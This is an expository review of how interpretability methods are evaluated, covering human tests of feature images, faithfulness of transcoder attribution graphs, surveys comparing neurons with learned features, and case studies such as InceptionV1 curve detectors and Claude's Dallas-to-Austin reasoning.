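Human tests of newer feature images often omit the comparison with dataset examples. Fel and colleagues adapted the covering task for MACO and recruited 191 people. They compared masked MACO images, unmasked MACO images, images from the 2017 method, and no images. This design can show which optimisation method helps more, but not whether either helps more than dataset examples.

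In the test of EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues also asked raters to describe what the images had in common. The raters' descriptions agreed with each other more for EnergyDPS than for MACO. Agreement is evidence that the images are clear, but people can agree on a description that is wrong about the unit.

Written descriptions raise a similar problem. Researchers have usually shown people a unit's strongest dataset examples and asked whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of those images that the description covers. Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs includes 300 of animals, 10 of which show dalmatians, and a unit is active only on the dalmatians. The description "animal" fits all 10 of the strongest examples, so its recall is perfect. But the other 290 animal photographs do not activate the unit, so the correlation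 between "contains an animal" and "activates the unit" is only 0.15.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore estimated the correlation over all inputs. Doing this directly would have cost about $108,000, partly because raters made mistakes on about 13 per cent of images. In the dalmatian example, that error rate would produce about 129 false reports of dalmatians and only 9 correct ones. The researchers reduced the cost to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining ratings in a way that allows for errors.

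In a comparison on two vision models, weighted lists such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" were the best descriptions overall, outperforming recent descriptions written by language models. Such a list can cover the several concepts a polysemantic unit responds to, as well as its weaker activations, which a single phrase based on the strongest examples often misses.

There seems to be little comparable evidence on attribution graphs. Recent work has concentrated on reducing the labour of reading them. *ADAG* automatically reproduced an earlier human analysis of how a model answers questions about state capitals, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features. To test directly whether a graph helps readers, researchers could ask people to predict the effect of switching off a supernode, and compare their accuracy with and without the graph. A plain list of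 the most influential features would be a useful baseline, since the graph's edges are worth the extra effort only if they improve those predictions.

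## Tests of whether an explanation matches the network's computation

An explanation can help people predict a unit's activations and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Researchers test for this by comparing the explanation with activity inside the network.

### Feature images and photographs of the same class

If a feature image for "cat" shows what a network looks for in photographs of cats, the image and the photographs should activate many of the same units on the way to the class score. Geirhos and colleagues checked this layer by layer in Inception-V1, using class images made with the 2017 method. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units' activations rather than their sizes, and put the result on a scale:

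score = (s_image − s_other) / (s_same − s_other).

Here s_image is the similarity between a class's feature image and its photographs, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_other is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If a layer had s_image = 0.32, s_same = 0.50 and s_other = 0.30, its score would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

The score stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. In those early and middle layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to the cat feature image than to photographs of pizzas. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. Differences in the earliest layers would not matter much, since an image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers are a more serious problem because units there respond to parts of objects,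 which a good feature image should contain.

However, an image could score low even if it shows the right parts. The zero point comes from comparing photographs with other photographs, which have a lot in common whatever their subject. A feature image could activate the right detectors, but its unnatural textures could lower the score by activating many other units as well.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to one visualisation method and only to output units, which they chose because each has a known class. They did not test hidden channels, where researchers most need feature images. Passing the check is necessary but does not prove that an explanation matches the network's computation, since two images can produce similar activations in a layer for different reasons. VITAL, for example, would probably score well simply because it matches activations in earlier layers.

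Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature images almost completely while its accuracy barely moves.

### How much of the output a graph accounts for

For attribution graphs, the simplest test is whether the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original. When Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer model, the two agreed on 50 per cent of prompts. They had selected prompts that the original model answered correctly but with a probability below 80 per cent, so the figure probably understates agreement on ordinary text. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 per cent for a CLT trained on GPT-2 Small.

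Ameisen and colleagues also give graph scores for one example, in which the model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone":

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the difference in replacement scores may come mainly from path length. About a fifth of the input to a typical node comes from errors, and a longer path is more likely to include one. If paths were as long here as on the prompt about capitals (2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders), the replacement scores would be roughly 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the actual scores. A CLT could therefore get a higher score by skipping steps that the original model takes.

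Bringing a replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's does not guarantee a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues describe fine-tuning per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 with this aim. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score worsened, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

The simplified diagrams that people read cover less than the full graphs. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score their supernode diagrams, because these leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Researchers who study circuits for a whole task do often score them, using

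(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m measures performance on the task, and "empty" means that they have removed every unit under study. Many papers call this output score faithfulness. Shi and colleagues describe work on subject–verb agreement in the language model Pythia-70M, in which circuits of about 100 learned features accounted for most of the model's performance. About 1,500 neurons were necessary to account for half of it. But the circuits that the researchers actually interpreted were smaller and scored only 0.21.

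These scores also depend on what replaces the removed units. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines this problem in language models. In the toy network at (2, 1), a circuit containing only h1 scores 1 if removing a neuron means setting it to zero, but 0.85 if it means setting the neuron to its average over the square of possible inputs (1.75 for h1 and 0.67 for h2). Neither choice is wrong, but a score means little unless the researchers say which one they used.

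### Whether perturbations have the predicted effects

Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, on 20 prompts and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They compared each change with the switched-off feature's influence on the later feature, calculated along all paths in the graph. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that ranking the effects by influence gave the same order as ranking them by measured change. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edge or its activation did.

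This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which others. However, influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each effect. A graph could therefore show every excitation as an inhibition and still have a correlation of 0.72.

Some of the agreement is also almost guaranteed, because these experiments hold attention fixed. One feature's direct effect on another is then a fixed linear sum that the graph already contains. If the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, so the informative result is whether C weakens too. The correlation covers both direct and indirect effects, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict the indirect ones.

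A broader test applies the same disturbance at one token to the original model and the local replacement model, then compares the changes at each later layer. One layer after the disturbance, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so for every 4 units of change in the right direction, the replacement model had 3 units in an irrelevant one. The similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the type of disturbance.

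The errors then compounded over later layers. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation denominators causes the errors in size. Larger CLTs did slightly worse than smaller ones, so adding features does not seem to solve the problem. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines.

These results are compatible with the successful tests of individual graphs, such as the one for "DAG", because those tests required much less precision. The researchers usually changed whole supernodes, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Sometimes they also needed a very strong intervention. For example, reversing the supernode for saying A in the second position had little effect on the acronym until they multiplied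 its activation by −5. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level. In principle, the graphs also predict the effect of changing any single feature at any layer, but those predictions are much less reliable.

Vision transformers show a similar gap between outputs and internal activity. Kim and colleagues improved their circuits by choosing features according to specific edges and by correcting noisy gradients. The table compares the basic and improved methods on three models, in per cent.

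| Model | Output score, basic | Output score, improved | Effect on later features, random circuit | Effect on later features, basic | Effect on later features, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.9 | 94.1 | 35.6 | 46.9 | 54.5 |
| DINOv2 | 58.9 | 85.1 | 33.9 | 42.2 | 54.8 |
| CLIP | 50.7 | 82.3 | 31.1 | 40.3 | 53.8 |

The improvements raised the output scores by 26 to 32 points, but the effect on later features by only 8 to 14. Even a correct circuit might not reach 100 per cent on the second measure, because later features also receive information from outside the circuit. Still, the improved circuits would look nearly complete if judged only by their output scores.

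Few of these tests check whether a simpler method would choose equally good features to change. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) made this comparison in *DifFRACT* for FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. They trained transcoders for 16 of its 57 blocks and drew graphs of what activated particular features. In ten experiments, annotators compared normal images with altered ones without knowing which intervention had caused the changes.

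In one experiment, researchers tried to overcome a colour prior, the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing only the target feature. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that tended to be active at the same time as the target. A second version of FLUX gave the same result, and a third model, SD3.5-medium, showed the same trend.

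The edges therefore contain useful information that co-activation alone does not provide. The experiments don't give a success rate for graphs in general, because the researchers chose their cases after looking through about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. But they kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the intervention later succeeded.

### The same output from a different mechanism

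There is often more than one way to compute the same output, so a transcoder can match a layer's output without using the same mechanism. On the Copenhagen prompt, only the per-layer graph had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. That graph and the CLT's can both fit the activations, but they predict different results if someone suppresses the Denmark features halfway through. The per-layer graph implies that later Copenhagen activity would weaken, while the CLT's implies that it would stay the same, because the early features have already supplied it to all the later layers.

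Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example in which the correct mechanism is known. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature just for p, although the original network treats p like any other list.

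The sparsity penalty encourages memorising p because the ordinary solution uses three active features for p, while a dedicated feature can handle it alone. Memorisation became more likely as Olah increased either the repetition or the pressure for sparsity.

Suppose the dedicated feature has the activation ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and writes this value to each of the first three outputs. At p, its activation is 1, which gives the correct outputs of 1, 1 and 1. When x1 is lowered to 0.9, the correct outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but with no other feature active, the transcoder gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The transcoder makes the second and third outputs depend on x1, which doesn't affect them in the original network. An attribution graph for p would show this false dependence even though the reconstruction error at p is zero.

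One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the original network's table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the dedicated feature's table has 1s in all nine entries. Penalising the difference removed the memorised feature in Olah's experiment, but left some of the other features slightly distorted. The penalty may not work as well in real models, because superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

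A transcoder's mechanism can differ from the original model's only to a limited extent, because the transcoder must match the model after every layer. A per-layer transcoder has only one nonlinear step to produce each match. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can differ more, because its early features can write directly to later layers.

### Networks with a known mechanism

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests whether CLTs misuse this freedom. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its mechanism exactly. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

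e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is active only if both XORs are true. For the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1, e and g are both 1, so i is 1.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders found the network's two steps. With enough pressure for sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Four of them represented the four input combinations that make the whole expression true.

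The two mechanisms respond differently to an intervention. If a researcher sets e to zero in the example above, the original network's i falls from 1 to 0. The CLT's circuit has no connection from e to i, so it predicts no change in i.

One commenter argued that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two algorithms can agree on every input and still be different. The difference matters for editing the network, as the intervention on e shows, but it may matter less if the goal is only to predict the network's outputs.

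The sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 4. Once a feature is strongly active, the tanh in the penalty makes extra decoder vectors add even less to it.

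Real language models show signs of the same bias. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers, while those from per-layer transcoders were spread fairly evenly across the layers. This evidence is only indirect, because the same pattern would appear if the early layers really did most of the computation.

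The two types of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The CLT's graph suggested that the model simply recalled "sell" from particular words. The per-layer transcoders' graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with features for forms of "sell".

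The researchers found that the verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Reversing the features, at 0.7 times their normal strength, changed the answer from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The model therefore probably has a general mechanism that the CLT missed. But nobody knows the true mechanism for this prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that the intermediate step might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

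They suggest penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, which would remove the reduced penalty for writing to many layers. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

A related problem affects crosscoders, sparse models trained jointly on several layers. Their decoder weights make their features appear to span many layers, but *fmxcoders* reports that each feature's activation depends on only one or two layers on average.

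Goodfire tested a CLT on a behaviour of GPT-2 Small that an earlier study had partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to predict a year after 1711. The earlier study had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire built a graph for this prompt, selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers, and measured those features' effects for other starting years.

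The match was partial. The top feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers and suppressed those below about 12, as it should for 1711, but it did much the same for other starting years and could wrongly promote 62 after 90. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. Features for even numbers and multiples of five had no clear equivalent in the earlier study.

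This does not show that the CLT found the wrong mechanism. Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, which favours features specific to 1711, whereas the earlier study combined many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature alone, but several narrow features might produce the general behaviour together. It did not switch the features off to test whether the model's behaviour depended on them.

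Addition poses a similar difficulty. Earlier work found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on a helix and add them with operations like those of trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues point out that attribution graphs do not recover this structure. The graphs show lookup-table features instead, perhaps because transcoder training preserves information but not geometry. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels, since the features for last digits and approximate size are similar to those the trigonometric account would suggest. But some important features, such as those for numbers that start with 95, do not fit that account.

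## Surveys of units: neurons compared with learned features

The features in Claude's addition graphs are one of several possible kinds of unit, and a graph or map is only as readable as its units. To measure readability, researchers sample units of one kind, score each by some rule and report how many pass. Much of the field gave up on neurons because of surveys from 2023. Surveys from late 2026 reach almost the opposite conclusion, partly because they count different things.

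### Early surveys and the move to learned features

The doubts began with individual neurons, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. A rater scored the model's neurons from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron.

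In the same year, an OpenAI project had one language model describe each neuron and another predict the neuron's activations from the description. Cammarata, who started the project, reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. A neuron could fail because it responded to a confusing mixture of things, or because the first model described it badly.

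Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons are active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose a text falls into one of four equally common cases, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model has to guess between two tokens in every case, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even if A and B have nothing in common.

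The researchers turned instead to a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i,

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any one token. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features for the 512 neurons, examined one set of 4,096 in detail, and argued that the typical feature is interpretable. Later work extended the approach to much larger models and to transcoders.

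### The 2026 case for neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents his October 2026 essay as a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often alongside smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In Qwen3 and many other recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is

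a = SiLU(g) × u.

If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if u is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the two signs have opposite effects on the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that strong positive and strong negative activations also come from nearly unrelated directions in the input, which is a good reason to treat the two signs as separate units.

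For image networks, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original, but judges 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easily interpretable in the new version. The automatic survey of 835 image networks, described earlier, gave the original InceptionV1 the highest average score. The two results are compatible because that score averages over many layers and measures only whether a unit's extreme images look alike.

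Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A rater who saw only the neuron after training might well call its inputs unrelated.

A companion study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons more systematically. It used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because the description "American states" would pass the test even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

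In a harder test, the researchers switched neurons off and inserted activations that a model had predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant use, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. An existing automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't include the name.

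A neuron always writes the same vector, apart from its size and sign, so a neuron that served two concepts with different outputs would tend to add both at once. Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also report that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. In a second part of the study, they try using neurons in safety work.

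### What each figure counts

| Survey | What it sampled | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons in a one-layer language model | Rater's score from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI project, 2023 | Neurons in a language model | Automatic description predicts activations | About 1.7% pass |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% pass |
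| Cammarata | Last-layer neurons in a modified InceptionV1 | Easily interpretable | 99–100% pass |
| Shone and Dunlap | Cases of a neuron adding to the output | Adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The table covers different models and different units, so its figures should not be read as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent. For example, a neuron that serves one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative counts as one mixed unit in a survey of neurons but as two clean units in a survey of poles.

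Raters also have to decide what counts as a single function. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. He counts these as related, but a stricter rater might not. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on this choice and on how far into the weak activations raters look, and he doesn't think a single score matters much.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a judge could tell examples of one unit from examples of another, using a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B. When the examples were each unit's strongest, the judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When they came from the whole range of activations, the judge did noticeably worse with neurons. The same units can therefore look clean or mixed depending on which examples a rater sees.

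How much text the rater sees also matters. *ADAG* took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, and traced the activations back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, a rater who looks only at nearby words may miss a neuron's pattern or name the wrong one. Text after the token can matter too. Some apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron occurred where the next word was "boat", which Cammarata's tool had missed because it covered only the preceding text.

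### How many neurons a reader would need

Concentrating on strong activations is reasonable only if the weak ones have little effect. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

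*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, points out that this test left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. However, ranking all the neurons together achieves the same loss with 12 per cent.

The reply also applies the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The number matters more for explaining a whole network, because nobody can read 286,000 labels for each token, even if every label is perfect. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token, but it reproduces the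 model's computation much less accurately than the 2.9 per cent limit would allow.

In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons in an expert look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet covered the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on token identity. Routing also wouldn't affect the estimate for Qwen3-32B, which has no experts. A labelling study of that estimate is planned.

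In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results rest on and suggests testing neurons on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a fair request, since a description that works on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations where people most want an explanation.

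### Where superposition occurs

Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. An influential example from 2020, which he helped to find, appeared to show the network spreading a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron uses that combination. He also trained InceptionV1 models over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. If superposition were the cause, he would have expected the smaller networks to pack unrelated concepts together.

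This is evidence against superposition in the neurons of one kind of image classifier, but it carries over less easily to language models. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared when concepts were rare, and a language model probably handles many more rare concepts than a classifier with 1,000 classes. The toy models show that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a given network has.

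The two sides may each be partly right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both would cause too much interference. She also cites the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, in which the MLP layers had fewer active subcomponents than neurons. That count comes from a single small model and depends on the decomposition being right.

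The residual stream of the one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* is crowded because it has 256 dimensions but has to distinguish 4,096 tokens. The harmful weight from "IN" to "utions" passes through this stream without going through any neurons, so it is evidence of superposition whether or not neurons are readable.

If each neuron represented exactly one feature, that would remove only part of the difficulty of mapping the whole network, because the virtual weights between neurons would presumably still contain interference.

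### What learned features add

In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, the learned features of transcoders reproduced both the MLP outputs and the model's predictions better than an equally sparse set of the most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the neurons they had kept. With this correction, the neurons matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP output less accurately.

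They conclude that some of what transcoders learn has little to do with the model's behaviour. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, and the usual transcoder loss does not reward that.

Some earlier work on circuits was also unfair to neurons because, as Arora and colleagues note, it used the outputs of MLP layers, where the last set of weights has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's performance on the task.

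Learned features still have a clear advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. Transcoder features and neurons could both separate texts with a phrase from texts without it, and the best neurons averaged 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while for neurons it almost never did. A neuron can respond slightly more to a phrase even when something else activates it most strongly. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 per cent.

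Combinations of neurons can also be easier to interpret than single neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron specific to red. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do respond specifically to red. This is a single case, but learned features are meant to resolve this kind of mixture.

### Splitting and absorption

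Learned features have faults too. One is feature splitting, in which one concept in a small dictionary (a set of learned features) becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures this with features for the first letter of a word. A simple classifier identifies words that begin with a given letter, using only the best feature, then the best two, and so on. If adding a feature improves the score by more than a threshold, the concept counts as split. In one autoencoder, the classifier needed two features for L and one for N. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders.

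Splitting makes it harder to find a general concept. It is one likely reason none of Haiku's features was active on all twelve prompts the model completes with "during".

Absorption is harder to notice because a feature fails to activate on some inputs that it should cover. Suppose the direction for "begins with L" is (1, 0), the direction for "lion" is (0, 1), and the word "lion" produces the activations (1, 1). Two separate features reproduce these activations exactly, but so does a single "lion" feature with the direction (1, 1). The sparsity penalty is lower for the single feature, so training produces an L feature that does not activate on "lion". The L feature's dataset examples all begin with L and its label looks correct, but an attribution graph for a prompt about a lion would have no node for the first letter. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in sparser autoencoders and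 in those with larger dictionaries.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes both faults by treating a concept as a set of data points. Splitting divides the set among several features, and absorption leaves the concept's feature inactive on some of the points. A survey that scores features only on examples that activate them can't detect these missing points, so a dictionary can have a high interpretability rate and still miss many instances of its own concepts.

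Researchers who use learned features as units also assume that a direction keeps its meaning when its strength changes or when another direction is added. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. Because he trained the vector to do this, ordinary features may not behave the same way, but the result shows that the assumption can fail. The same doubt applies to neurons, since each neuron adds multiples of one vector.

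### Features that are nearly neurons

Many learned features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders and called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, neuron features made up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary but 57.9 per cent of the activity. For the largest model, the figures were 37.1 and 82.8 per cent. Neuron features were much less common in early layers.

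In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron. Learned features may therefore look cleaner partly because they leave out a neuron's weaker activations, which a researcher could also do by setting a threshold.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that both had learned.

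| Features in the dictionary | Found again in the second run | Of these, neuron features | Share of activity from features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of features that recurred. The million-feature transcoder had about as many stable features as the layer has neuron poles (20,480).

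Features that recur across runs are the safest to treat as part of the model. Others may still represent something real, since two runs could split the same concept differently and so fail to match. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents the phrases and colours that only the transcoder separates cleanly.

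## Case studies: mechanisms found and prompts where tracing failed

Surveys can show that a network's units are interpretable, but not what the network does with them. In a case study, researchers take one behaviour, trace the units behind it, describe how they interact, and then test the description, usually by changing some of the units. Hohman and colleagues' graph for tench was never tested, but most of the cases below were.

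### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best-known case from image networks is a set of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that respond to curves. In 2020, *Curve Detectors* reported that each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. Brightness, texture and colour make no difference. Together the neurons cover all orientations, and they are active at only about 10 per cent of positions. The network learned to detect curves although it was trained only to classify photographs.

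Curves are easier to study than dogs' heads because a program can draw them precisely at any radius and orientation. The weights also give a fairly simple explanation of how curve detectors work. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes later curve detectors as combinations of earlier ones that respond to smaller curves. Earlier detectors for curves that bend the same way excite the later neuron, and those for curves that bend the opposite way inhibit it.

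The inhibition helps separate curves from straight lines. Suppose the two kinds of earlier detector have weights of 1 and −1. If a curve activates them at 0.8 and 0.1, the later neuron's net input is 0.7. If a straight line activates both at 0.4, the net input is 0.

To test the explanation, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1, and showed both networks the same synthetic curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations, so the algorithm is sufficient to produce this behaviour. But because the comparison used drawn curves, it reveals little about what else InceptionV1's neurons respond to in photographs.

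The list of detectors was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers, with up to eight times as many features as neurons. The autoencoders revealed more curve detectors and showed that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to interpretable features.

### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or have memorised a similar sentence.

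In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features promote features for saying "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin, which act as a shortcut.

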